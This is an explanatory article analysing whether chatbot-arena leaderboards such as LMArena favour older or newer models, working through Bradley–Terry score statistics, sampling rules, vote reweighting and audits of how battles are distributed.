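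The company tested changes by randomly assigning users to versions of the site. On one recommendation page, a separate pool of promising new items raised engagement with little-seen items by 17%. Giving the ranking model better information, including the change in training, raised it by 19%, and the simple bonus for items with few views raised it by 3%. These figures are sums of results from tests run at different times, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the disadvantage came from poor predictions about new items, which extra exposure alone would not fix.

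Promoting items too prominently can still harm a platform. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) describes a live test in which moving little-seen items to higher positions gave them much more exposure but significantly worsened the platform's performance measures. The boost did not have to be large, though. On average it supplied only about 40% of the minimum exposure the researchers wanted each item to have, and the ordinary recommender then supplied the rest.

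### What made promotion work

Promotion helped where position largely determined what people tried. An unseen joke near the bottom of 1,000 items had almost no chance of getting a vote, however funny it was, and moving it up gave it a chance. Promotion has less to correct when people try many items, as in the third music experiment, or when every page gets plenty of visits.

The success of promotion also depended on people recognising a good item once they tried it. Both the joke site and the video platform gave new items a temporary boost, after which the items' visibility depended on people's reactions. A permanent boost would have kept bad items visible too. Promoting only items that few people had seen, and keeping most of the best positions for proven ones, limited the harm from showing bad items.

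None of these studies shows that items have to be chosen at random. Pandey and colleagues shuffled the unseen jokes but did not test any other order. Random order makes sense when a site has no information about its new items, but Pinterest and the video platform had enough information to start with the promising ones.

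## Whether more votes raise a Bradley–Terry score

On the music and joke sites, a download or a "funny" vote could only add to an item's total, whereas an arena vote can also count against a model. Arena tells its users that more voting makes the leaderboard more "reliable and representative", but extra votes mainly improve reliability. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes voters correctly, more votes make a score more certain and leave its expected value almost unchanged.

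The number of votes can still matter if a model's early luck affects how many battles it gets later. It can also matter if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, because a model's score then depends on which opponents it met.

### What one more vote does

To score a model, the fitting program looks for the value at which the wins predicted by the formula add up to the wins the model actually has. Suppose that all of a model's opponents score 1,400, and that other battles have already settled that figure. The solution is then:

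score = 1,400 + 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

Here w is the share of battles the model won. The formula does not include the number of battles, so a model with 64 wins from 100 battles and a model with 32,000 wins from 50,000 both score 1,500.

A single vote does move the score. If the 1,500-point model has 1,000 votes, another win adds about 0.27 points and a loss subtracts about 0.48. But the model wins 64% of the time, so the gains and losses cancel on average, and its score can climb only if it wins more often than the score predicts.

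Very small samples are a partial exception. Because the formula is curved, a model that truly beats its opponents 64% of the time will score about 2 points too high on average after 50 votes, and about 0.1 points too high after 1,000. This gives strong newcomers a slight advantage. However, Arena describes an optional penalty on extreme scores in an extended version of its method. The penalty would pull scores towards 1,000, most strongly for models with few votes, so a strong newcomer would start a little too low and rise as its votes came in.

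Arena's original Elo ratings had a larger problem of this kind, because a new model began at an assigned rating and moved toward the right one only as it played. The speed depended on the constant K. With K at 32, a model facing evenly matched opponents halves the error in its starting rating in about 15 battles. Its rating then keeps fluctuating, with a typical error of about 53 points, however many battles it plays. With K at 4, the typical error falls to about 19 points, but halving the starting error takes about 120 battles.

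Before the switch to Bradley–Terry, Chiang and colleagues looked for an Elo K-factor that kept ratings stable but let new models move up quickly. They settled on averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the battles. LMArena points out that a score fitted to all the votes together converges to the true value, if one exists, while a rating updated battle by battle never does.

### How fast the uncertainty shrinks

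The calculation below is original. It assumes evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, and votes that are independent of each other.

A model with a 50% chance of winning each battle will have a win share close to 50% after n battles, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. After 1,000 battles, that is 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, the Bradley–Terry curve rises by ln(10)/1,600 for each point of score, so one percentage point of win share is worth about 6.95 points. Multiplying the two gives:

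standard error ≈ 695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

| Votes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7 | ±68 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±21.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±6.8 |
| 50,000 | 1.6 | ±3.0 |

Halving the width of a score's confidence interval takes four times as many votes. Going from 1,000 votes to 50,000 makes the interval about seven times narrower but does not change its expected centre.

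These figures are close to Arena's published intervals. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of Arena's table from June 2025, lists an interval of +4/−5 for a model with 24,316 votes, where the formula gives ±4.4, and ±5 for a model with 12,327 votes, where the formula gives ±6.1.

An exact match would be surprising. Battles against mismatched opponents give less information about a model's score. Against opponents 400 points weaker or stronger, the standard error is about 604/√n. Draws narrow the interval, because a draw counts as half a win, which is never far from the expected result. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of Arena battles in which 30–40% ended in draws. If 35% of battles between evenly matched models are draws, the interval shrinks by about a fifth. Dependence between votes would widen it.

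### How uncertainty can favour a newcomer

A new model's wide interval means its score could be too high or too low, and a ranking can favor models whose scores are too high. Suppose an established leader has a true score of 1,500 and so many votes that its estimated score is almost exact. Ten new models each have a true score of 1,480 and 1,000 votes. Each new model has only about a 3% chance of scoring above 1,500, but the chance that at least one does is about 30%. The highest-scoring one would then take first place by luck, and further votes would probably lower its score.

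Arena calculates the range of ranks that it shows for each model, called the rank spread, from the models' intervals:

best rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank of M = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

In the hypothetical three-model leaderboard below, the newcomer and the established model have the same score, but the newcomer has about 1,000 votes and the established model has about 50,000.

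| | Score | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,500 ± 3 | 1,497 to 1,503 | 1 | 2 |
| Newcomer | 1,480 ± 21 | 1,459 to 1,501 | 1 | 3 |
| Established model | 1,480 ± 3 | 1,477 to 1,483 | 2 | 3 |

The newcomer's interval reaches 1,501, just past the leader's lower end of 1,497, so its best rank is 1. The established model's interval stops at 1,483, which puts it clearly behind the leader. The newcomer has a better best rank than the established model because it has fewer votes, even though, on these numbers alone, the chance that it is truly better than the leader is about 3%.

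This happens with real votes too. The example output on the page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that calculates the scores, lists a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,074.8 ± 10.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 at 1,074.5 ± 7.3. Applying Arena's formula to this output gives Gemini a best rank of 2 and DeepSeek a best rank of 3.

The difference mattered more when Arena displayed each model's best rank. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the site's default rank was one plus the number of models that are "statistically better". Chiang and colleagues define rank the same way in their 2024 paper. Under that rule, the newcomer in the table would have shared first place with the leader, and the established model would have ranked second. In the June 2025 table, four models with scores from 1,422 to 1,428 share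 rank 3.

Chiang and colleagues chose the rule because it makes it very unlikely that any model ranks lower than it deserves. Swapping the two ends of the intervals would instead protect against ranking a model too high. The old display therefore resolved uncertainty in every model's favor, which helped newcomers most because their scores were the most uncertain. Arena has since changed the rank column to a raw rank, which follows the order of the scores and gives each model its own place, with the rank spread shown beside it. The scores and intervals stayed the same. The change removes the newcomer's advantage from the main rank, though the newcomer's rank spread would still begin at 1.

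The ends of a rank spread also call for some caution. The intervals in the Arena-Rank example extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated score, so each has a 95% chance of containing its model's true score. On a leaderboard with 427 models, about 21 true scores would fall outside such intervals. A rank depends on all the scores at once, and Chiang and colleagues note that it technically requires wider intervals that hold for every model together.

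People add to the problem by checking a newcomer's rank many times as its votes come in, because each check is another chance for the 95% interval to be wrong. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rank intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them.

### When early luck decides who gets more votes

The discussion so far has assumed that the number of votes a model receives does not depend on its results. If a site instead gives more battles to models that are doing well, average scores can become biased.

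*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) considers a researcher who samples from several options and uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. It proves that the average result for each option is, in expectation, at or below its true value, and strictly below if the option's results affect how often the researcher samples it. The proof assumes that the researcher favours options with better results, other things being equal, and that when the researcher passes over an option, its exact results don't affect which of the others comes next.

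This happens even though the researcher favours good results, because an option that starts luckily gets more trials, which bring its average back down towards the truth, while one that starts unluckily gets fewer trials, so its average stays too low.

Their smallest example uses three tosses of two fair coins. The researcher tosses each coin once, then gives the third toss to the one that landed heads, or to coin 1 if both landed the same way. Coin 1 misses a second toss only if it landed tails and coin 2 landed heads.

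| First toss of coin 1 | First toss of coin 2 | Expected final share of heads for coin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 75% |
| Heads | Tails | 75% |
| Tails | Tails | 25% |
| Tails | Heads | 0% |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average is 43.75%, even though the coin is fair. The bias comes from the last case, in which a bad start goes uncorrected. Coin 2 also averages 43.75%.

The bias is usually much smaller in larger samples. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated it for a family of methods that weigh an option's past results against how little the researcher knows about it. For options tied for best, the shortfall is on the order of the standard error times a factor that shrinks very slowly as draws increase. For clearly worse options, or for a single best one, it is much smaller relative to the standard error.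 For two options that each succeed half the time, with 100,000 draws in total, their formula gives a shortfall of about a twentieth of a standard error under UCB1, a standard method of this type. Methods that explore more have less bias but draw more often from inferior options.

A cruder rule could bias an arena's scores more. In another invented example, many newcomers join with a true score of 1,500, and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The site then gives 9,000 more votes to every newcomer whose estimated score is above 1,500 and none to the others. The unlucky half stay 8.8 points too low on average. The extra votes dilute the lucky half's early luck, leaving them only 0.9 points too high on average. Overall, newcomers end up about 4 points too low.

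The same rule would hardly affect a model that already had 50,000 votes, because its typical error is under 2 points. The rule therefore disadvantages newcomers, which is a form of age bias, but not the form that preferential attachment describes. The extra votes lowered the lucky models' scores, while the unlucky models did not get the votes that would have corrected theirs.

Nie and colleagues proved their result for simple averages, so it does not carry over exactly to an arena. Bradley–Terry scores are relative, so they cannot all be too low at once. The error comes from treating models differently. Arena creates a link between luck and votes by giving leading models extra battles. Giving every newcomer extra battles, whatever its early score, would reduce the problem. Another remedy is to use separate data that played no part in deciding what to sample. Nie and colleagues tested this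 approach and a more elaborate statistical correction. An arena could use the simpler approach by reserving some battles for pairs of models chosen without regard to score, and ranking the models from those battles alone.

### When the score depends on the opponents

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the result of every pairing. If that is wrong, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs met and how often. The robust standard errors that Chiang and colleagues use allow for a wrong formula, but they only describe the uncertainty around the best fit for a particular mix of pairs. More votes from a lopsided mix would narrow the interval around a score but would not remove the skew caused by the mix.

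Ties show how this could happen. Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are equally good. Tang and colleagues found that ties depend more on the prompt than on the gap between the two models' ratings, which made little difference. Ties were 37% more likely than usual on the prompts that an AI judge rated easiest. Leaving ties out when updating the ratings improved predictions of later battles by 1–3%. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) address such problems by adding a separate component for ties to the statistical model.

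Suppose that 30% of prompts end in a tie whichever models answer, and that the Bradley–Terry formula is right about the rest. Counting ties as half-wins then shrinks the gaps between models, and it shrinks large gaps more than small ones:

| Lead on the other prompts | Win share, counting ties as half | Lead in the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 59.8% | 69 points |
| 400 points | 78.6% | 226 points |

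If a model is 400 points better than an old reference model and the two meet directly, the fit puts it 226 points ahead. If they never meet and are linked only by a chain of models 100 points apart, each of which has faced its neighbours, the fit adds up four leads of 69 points and puts it 276 points ahead. In this example, a model that joined in time to face the reference model could score 50 points lower than an equally good model that joined later.

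The one-number assumption can also fail because voters disagree. For instance, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues found in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) that rankings varied greatly between languages.

### What reweighting can correct

Arena gives more weight to votes from rare pairings to try to remove the influence of the mix of opponents. It introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025, explaining that new models start with fewer votes and retired ones can no longer collect any. Moondra and colleagues write the weight of each vote as 1 divided by the share of all votes that compare the same two models. With these weights, every pair that has met counts equally in the fit, whether it has 50 votes or 5,000.

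Suppose a new model wins 60% of its battles against model A and 40% against model B, although A and B both score 1,400. The site has matched it against A 900 times and against B only 100 times, so its overall win share is 58%, which gives it a score of 1,456. Weighting the two pairs equally lowers its win share to 50% and its score to 1,400, as if the site had split the battles evenly.

The correction makes the score less certain because it relies heavily on the 100 votes against B. The 1,000 votes carry only as much information as 360 evenly divided ones, and the interval widens from about ±22 to about ±36. Arena also reported wider intervals and more ties in rank after the change, especially for models with few votes.

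Having fewer battles does not lower a model's expected score, so new models need no compensation for it. LMArena describes the reweighting as a way "to ensure fair treatment" of models with fewer battles in its announcement of Arena-Rank, but the weights correct for an unusual mix of opponents. This correction can raise a new model's score or, as in this case, lower it.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, makes the stronger claim that the reweighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This is too strong as a general statement, but it is roughly right if the site fixes those probabilities without looking at the results and every pair of models has met often enough.

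Weighting votes by how often a pair has met does not undo the effect of early luck, because all votes between the same two models get the same weight and their win share does not change. If the site stopped showing an unlucky newcomer, its score would still be 8.8 points too low on average.

A different kind of weighting could correct this. Chiang and colleagues estimate each pair's win rate by dividing each result by the probability that the site would draw that pair at that moment. The estimate is unbiased even if those probabilities depend on earlier votes, as long as every pair always has some chance of being drawn. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of correction does not work for methods that always pick the option with the highest index, because the other options then have no chance of being picked.

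Weighting cannot help with pairs of models that have never met, because they have no votes to weight. A leaderboard with 427 models has 90,951 pairs, many of which cannot meet. A model that Arena retired in 2024 has not faced one that joined in 2026. Arena's policy also requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two unreleased models never meet. The weighting therefore equalises only the pairs that have met, and this set differs between old and new models.

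The program can still score two models on the same scale if they never battled each other, as long as a chain of battles connects them. If no battles connected two groups of models, one could add 50 points to every model in one group and the fit would be just as good. Ameli and Zhuang (2025) start from a connected network of competitors in their ranking method. Arena uses battles against models that no longer appear on the leaderboard, which preserves some of the links between old models and new ones.

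If the Bradley–Terry formula is right, a chain gives the correct gap on average, but with more uncertainty. With five links of 1,000 battles each, the interval is about ±48 points, compared with ±21.5 for 1,000 direct battles. If the formula is wrong, the chain can give a different gap from a direct comparison, as in the example with ties. However the existing votes are weighted, only new battles would reveal the difference. Chiang and colleagues ran new battles in 2023 by bringing the retired March version of GPT-4 back to the site.

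## How arenas choose which models receive votes

The platform decides which models battle each other. If its rules give high-ranking models more battles, they create the link from rank to votes, one of the two links that preferential attachment needs. Arena's rules treat most models alike but allow some exceptions. A few other arenas let users pick one of the two models, so a model's popularity can more directly affect how many votes it receives.

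### Arena's sampling rules

Under the policy Arena published in April 2026, a public model's chance of appearing in a battle is "typically uniform", but Arena may adjust it, for example by giving more battles to new or leading public models. Arena says its aims are to give users a good experience and to evaluate every public model accurately.

An undated version of the policy seems to be more recent, since it covers agent mode and Arena opened its agent leaderboard only in June 2026. This version keeps the uniform rule and the two aims, and still allows adjustments, but no longer mentions new or leading models. Arena may have stopped giving these models extra battles, or it may only have stopped describing the practice.

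Both versions share several other rules. Arena lists a public model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it continues without pause and publishes the score at the end, so a company can't withdraw the model after a poor start. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. At that minimum, public models would fill 120 of the 200 places in every 100 battles, and unreleased models the other 80.

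Each vote compares two models, so with uniform sampling, a model's daily votes are twice the site's daily total divided by the number of models in rotation. In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues reported 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day and about 50 models. If all 50 had been in rotation and the site had collected 1,500 votes a day, each model would have received about 60 a day. A new model would have needed about 17 days to reach 1,000 votes.

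Older models still end up with more votes under this rule because they have been collecting them for longer. But they probably didn't also have a faster start, as early nodes did in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. Between January 2024 and November 2026, Arena's total votes grew about 38-fold while the number of models grew about eightfold, so a new model today probably collects votes faster than the early models did when they were new.

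### Extra battles for newcomers and for leaders

Extra battles for newcomers and extra battles for leaders have very different effects on vote counts. Arena's policy doesn't specify the size of either increase, so this example uses invented numbers. A site has 100 public models and 10,000 battles a day. Ten leaders and five newcomers are each three times as likely to appear as each of the remaining models.

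| | Votes per day | Votes after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, if sampling were uniform | 200 | 73,000 |
| Ordinary model | 154 | 56,000 |
| Newcomer, with extra battles for 30 days | 462, then 154 | 65,000 |
| Model that leads all year | 462 | 168,000 |

The newcomer gains about 9,000 votes in its first month and then collects votes at the ordinary rate, so its early gain stays fixed and matters less as the totals grow. The leader's vote advantage over the ordinary models grows every day it leads.

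Giving newcomers extra battles is a form of promotion. Like the promotion that Pandey and colleagues tested on the joke site, it is temporary and goes to items that few people have seen, whatever their quality. But it is not random, because every newcomer gets it. It also shortens the wait for a place on the leaderboard. In the 2024 example, a newcomer with three times the usual chance of appearing would reach 1,000 votes in about six days instead of 17. This can help many models. Arena's changelog lists 13 that joined the text leaderboard in September 2026 alone.

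When an arena shows new models more often, users see more untested models, some of them weak, and established models collect votes more slowly. The slower rate hardly matters for a model that already has 50,000 votes.

Arena gives leading models extra battles, so rank affects how many votes a model receives. This is the closest that Arena's stated rules come to preferential attachment, but the extra battles depend on a model's score, not on how many votes it already has, and they go to another model when the leader falls behind.

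If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the leader's additional votes only make its score more precise. The formula for evenly matched opponents gives the leader an interval of about ±1.7 points after a year, compared with ±2.9 for an ordinary model. The added precision is useful at the top of the list, where a few points can separate first place from second. Leading models also tend to give better answers, so users probably enjoy battles that include them more. Arena does not state in its policy which of its two aims the extra battles for leaders serve.

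Giving extra battles to both new models and leading models could cause problems. A new model with lucky early votes might keep getting extra battles, first because it is new and then because it is leading. An equally good model with unlucky early votes would drop to the ordinary rate and take longer to recover. The harm would be smaller than in the earlier example of a cruder rule, because the unlucky model would still get battles.

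Arena's actual rates may differ from its stated policy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, found that companies with higher scores tended to have more battles. Giving leading models extra battles would produce that pattern, but so would several other things, such as companies with good models entering more models.

### A rule that sends votes where they are most needed

Chiang and colleagues described a different way of choosing pairs in 2024, called active sampling. The site estimates how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about each pair, and draws pairs in proportion to that reduction:

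P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and v is the estimated variance of its results, meaning how much they differ from one vote to the next. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after one more vote.

For pairs with more than a few votes, the difference is close to √v / (2 × n^1.5). If two pairs have equally variable results but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the site is about eight times as likely to draw the pair with 100. Each vote a pair receives makes the site less likely to draw it again, which is the opposite of preferential attachment.

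Closely matched pairs also get more battles, because their results are harder to predict. With a simple win-or-lose variance, a pair that splits its votes evenly is about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with the same number of votes split 90 to 10. But a close contest between two weak models gets the same priority as one between two strong models, so the rule does not favour models just because they rank highly.

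Newcomers benefit without any special provision for them. Suppose that a site has 20 models and every pair has 500 votes. A twenty-first model joins, with equally variable results. If the other pairs stay at 500 votes, the rule gives the newcomer these shares of all battles:

| Newcomer's votes against each opponent | Newcomer's total votes | Share of battles that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 93% |
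| 100 | 2,000 | 54% |
| 250 | 5,000 | 23% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 9.5% |

The last figure is what each of the 21 models would get under uniform sampling. The newcomer's extra battles shrink as evidence about it builds up, much as Pinterest's bonus for little-seen items shrinks as they accumulate views, so no one has to decide when a model stops being new. But a site that followed the rule strictly would show the newcomer to almost every user for its first few hundred votes, which would be tiresome for users if the model were bad. The formula also divides by n, so the site needs some other way to choose a pair's first battle.

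Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, treated those scores as the truth, and generated new votes from them. They counted how many votes each method needed to reach a set precision:

| | Random pairs | Active sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates of all the pairs | 6,800 | 4,400 |
| Scores of the models | 17,200 | 16,400 |

Random sampling needed 54% more votes to estimate the win rates but only 5% more to estimate the scores, probably because a Bradley–Terry score pools a model's results against all its opponents, so a shortage of votes for one pair has little effect. Since Arena ranks models by score, it loses little accuracy by sampling uniformly, at least when all the models start together, as they did in this simulation. It could lose more accuracy for models added later, but the simulation did not include any.

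### Battles inside direct chats

Direct chats, where users choose the model, produced no votes until 2026. That February, Arena (2026) announced in *Arena Experiments: Battles in Direct* that direct chats would occasionally include battles. The user votes and then returns to the direct chat.

The site draws both models in each battle at random, so a model does not get more battles when more people chat with it. Both models continue the user's conversation with their chosen model from where it left off.

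When Arena began to count these votes in May, it said that over the following month it would add those collected since March. It warned that models active in that period might gain votes and that their scores might shift slightly. The new votes come from longer and harder prompts than usual, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Users can skip a vote, and Arena discards those battles, so every vote it counts is a clear choice between the two answers.

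Arena found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model in the earlier conversation. It has not said how large either effect was, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rankings would have differed without a correction.

To correct for them, Arena added two terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. For a battle in a direct chat, the calculation in effect replaces the difference between the two scores with:

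lead of the left model = a − b + d + s × (A − B)

Here a and b are the scores of the left and right models, and d is the advantage of being on the left. A is 1 if the left model comes from the same organisation as the earlier conversation and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for the right model. The program estimates d, s and the scores together from the votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* explains how Arena uses the same technique for answer length and formatting. Giving an outside influence its own term means the model's score no longer has to account for it.

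The left-side bias would have had little effect on ratings anyway if the site assigns sides at random, because the bias then helps each model as often as it hurts it. Even a 50-point advantage for the left would only make a true 100-point lead look like 98 points.

The same-organisation advantage is more serious because it does not even out across companies. Suppose it is worth 30 points, and 40% of direct chats are with one company's models and 2% with another's. Without a correction, the first company's models would gain about 12 points on average in these battles, and the second's about 0.6. If direct chats supplied a quarter of each model's votes, the first company's models would gain roughly 3 points in overall score and the second's almost nothing. That difference could change the order of models near the top.

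This would favour established companies more than old models. A new model from a company that many people already use would have an advantage from its first day over an equally good new model from an unknown company.

### Why the earlier conversation matters

Arena had seen a related effect in ordinary battles. A redesign of the site in May 2025 let users continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. The site gave both models the winning answer from the previous round or, after a tie, gave each model the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examines this in 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. About 70% of votes under the new design were the first in their conversation.

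Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds than in the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop between the first and second rounds was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop was smaller still. In the same comparison, the win rates of OpenAI's models sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in the first.

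One explanation is that a model writes better when it continues text in a style like its own. Another is that users who preferred one Gemini answer tend to like the next one too. The 2025 data can't separate these explanations, because in most conversations that continued from a Gemini answer, the user had just voted for that answer. Direct chats have the same ambiguity, since the user chose the model.

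These results also suggest a weakness in the correction. Arena describes a single same-organisation term, which would apply the same adjustment to every company. If Gemini models gain a lot from their own earlier answers and OpenAI's gain little, an average adjustment would correct Gemini models too little and OpenAI's too much.

Carrying answers forward could also give companies whose models win often a small advantage that compounds within a conversation. Their models' answers more often become the starting point for the next battle, where their models may do better. The effect probably can't grow very large, because most votes come from first rounds and the next pair is drawn afresh. It may also have weakened since 2025, because Arena now tells users that earlier context may not carry over between pairs.

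Another experiment lets users influence which models they see without choosing them by name. *Arena Experiments: Fast Mode* (Arena, 2026) describes a button that sometimes appears while both answers are loading and, when pressed, replaces the two models with faster ones. The button disappears once text starts to arrive, so users can't use it to reject an answer they have begun to read. If the strongest new models take longer to answer, the experiment would give them fewer votes, though it would not directly lower their scores.

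### Arenas where users pick one of the models

On some other arenas, users influence which models compete. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. Users talk to any model they like, and occasionally they are offered a comparison between that model's answer and one from an opponent that the application selects. They can decline before seeing either answer, and the application hides both models' names until they vote.

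After the vote, the application encourages the user to switch to the winner. A winning model therefore gains users, which makes it available for more battles. Arena's design mostly avoids this loop.

Scale AI tries to break the loop with the active-sampling formula of Chiang and colleagues. It draws a pool of pairs that need more votes, then waits for users who are already talking to one of the two models in a pair. It also adds a term to its score calculation for the model already in the conversation, similar to Arena's same-organisation term. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model in chats, but battles were spread more evenly across models than chats were. Despite its popularity, GPT-4.1 shared third place among 13 models in September 2025.

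This arrangement lets a newcomer collect votes as the opponent before anyone chooses to chat with it. But two unpopular models will rarely be compared. If 40% of users are talking to a popular model and 2% to each of two newcomers, 42% of users could judge the popular model against a given newcomer, but only 4% could judge the newcomers against each other. Scale AI acknowledges that the waiting step keeps the site from following the formula exactly.

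In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on data analysis, the user uploads a dataset, describes a task and chooses one model, and the site adds a second. The site shows the two reports in random positions without model names, but the user knows that one came from the chosen model and could try to recognise it. New models must first pass a reliability screening, but the paper does not describe any extra battles for them.

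Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The number of battles per model ranged from 102 to 551, as these examples show:

| Model | Rank | Battles | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 366 | 1,813 to 1,913 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 551 | 1,683 to 1,768 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 102 | 1,537 to 1,683 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 527 | 1,312 to 1,386 |

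Score and number of battles are almost unrelated across all 12 models (rank correlation about −0.13), whereas highly ranked models should have more battles if users mostly chose them. Age does not obviously explain the differences in battle counts either. Of the four models with the fewest battles, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 are older than the leader, while Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are newer.

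Sun and colleagues do not explain why the number of battles differs so much between models. They don't report when each model joined or how often users selected it, and the site's own choice of second model could have offset the users' preferences. With only 12 models, chance could also hide a moderate relationship between rank and number of battles. Still, the fourth-ranked model has about a fifth as many battles as the eleventh, so a large number of votes on this site does not indicate a high rank.

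## What audits and leaderboard records show about age, votes and rank

The models that joined Arena in 2023 quickly fell behind newer ones. They should still be near the top if arena votes favored older models the way links on the early web favored older pages.

### How long models stay on top

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024. In August 2024, 80% of model appearances were by models rated above every model from May 2023. A model drawn from the August 2024 battles would score about 78% on average against one drawn from the May 2023 battles, equivalent to a lead of roughly 220 rating points.

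First place has also changed hands often. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 audit of Arena, reports that Google's Gemini Exp 1114 took the lead on November 14, 2024, a new version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another experimental Gemini took it back on the 21st. Peter Smith, on the website Aigazine, describes an LMArena analysis in which top models held first place for about 35 days on average and most left the top ten after around seven months. His account is second-hand and does not explain how the figures were calculated, but the record of Claude 3 Opus fits it. The model had fallen to 139th when Smith wrote and to 262nd by November 2026.

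These records rule out a strong age bias but not a weak one. A gain of 220 points in 15 months is about 15 points a month. If old models had 20 points they hadn't earned, new models would make up the difference with about six weeks of progress at that pace, and the turnover would look much the same.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' test results into a capability index that does not use votes. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. If early votes protected leaders on Arena, leads should last longer there than on the index, but the average lead Smith reports for Arena is 35 days, which gives no sign of that. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI reports the longest leads and Smith reports the average.

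### Votes and listing dates

In October 2025, several models shared first place on Arena's text leaderboard, which still displayed each model's best plausible rank. Their vote counts come from LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, and the two listing dates come from Arena's changelog:

| Model | On Arena | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | In battles by 28 February 2025 | 14,644 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 Thinking | Listed on 18 August 2025 | 21,340 |
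| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | Listed on 3 October 2025 | 6,312 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also shared first place, with 54,137 votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking had reached the top within two weeks of its listing, with less than an eighth as many votes. The oldest model in the table had fewer votes than one that joined about six months later, so older models don't always have more votes. But data on a few leading models on one date can't show how votes and age relate across the whole leaderboard.

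Studies of that relation have to account for a change in how Arena counts votes. On 5 August 2025, Arena began counting battles against models no longer on the leaderboard toward each model's total. This raised the totals without any new voting and left the scores unchanged. The totals probably rose most for older models, which had met more of the models since removed.

The programmer Simon Willison, summarising the audit, wrote that the longer a model stays, "the more chance it has to win competitions and bubble to the top". That would be true if models were ranked by their number of wins, but it isn't true of a Bradley–Terry score.

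### How Arena distributed battles

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed outside study of how Arena distributes battles. Several of the auditors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study because one of Cohere's open models, Aya Expanse, seemed to be getting few battles. They combined about two million battles with old copies of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

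Arena's published data leave out private variants, the unreleased models that developers test under anonymous labels. To identify them, the auditors wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, and asked both models in each battle who they were. The answers let the auditors match most of the private variants to their makers. The script did not affect the ranking because Arena discards votes from such conversations.

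*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses these battles to calculate each model's daily sampling rate, then compares developers by the highest rate any of their models reached. The peak was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

Comparing peaks exaggerates the differences between companies. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles, so the true rate that day could have been from about 25% to 43%. The script also recorded 25 Google models and only one from Reka, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high day. Still, a true rate of 3% could not produce an observed rate of 34% by chance.

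### New models or large companies

The auditors' detailed figures help to separate a model's age from its maker. These are the highest daily rates for six models:

| Model | Developer | Version from | Highest daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | July 2024 | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | OpenAI | February 2025 | 34.0% |
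| Gemma 3 27B | Google | March 2025 | 10.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | March 2025 | 3.3% |

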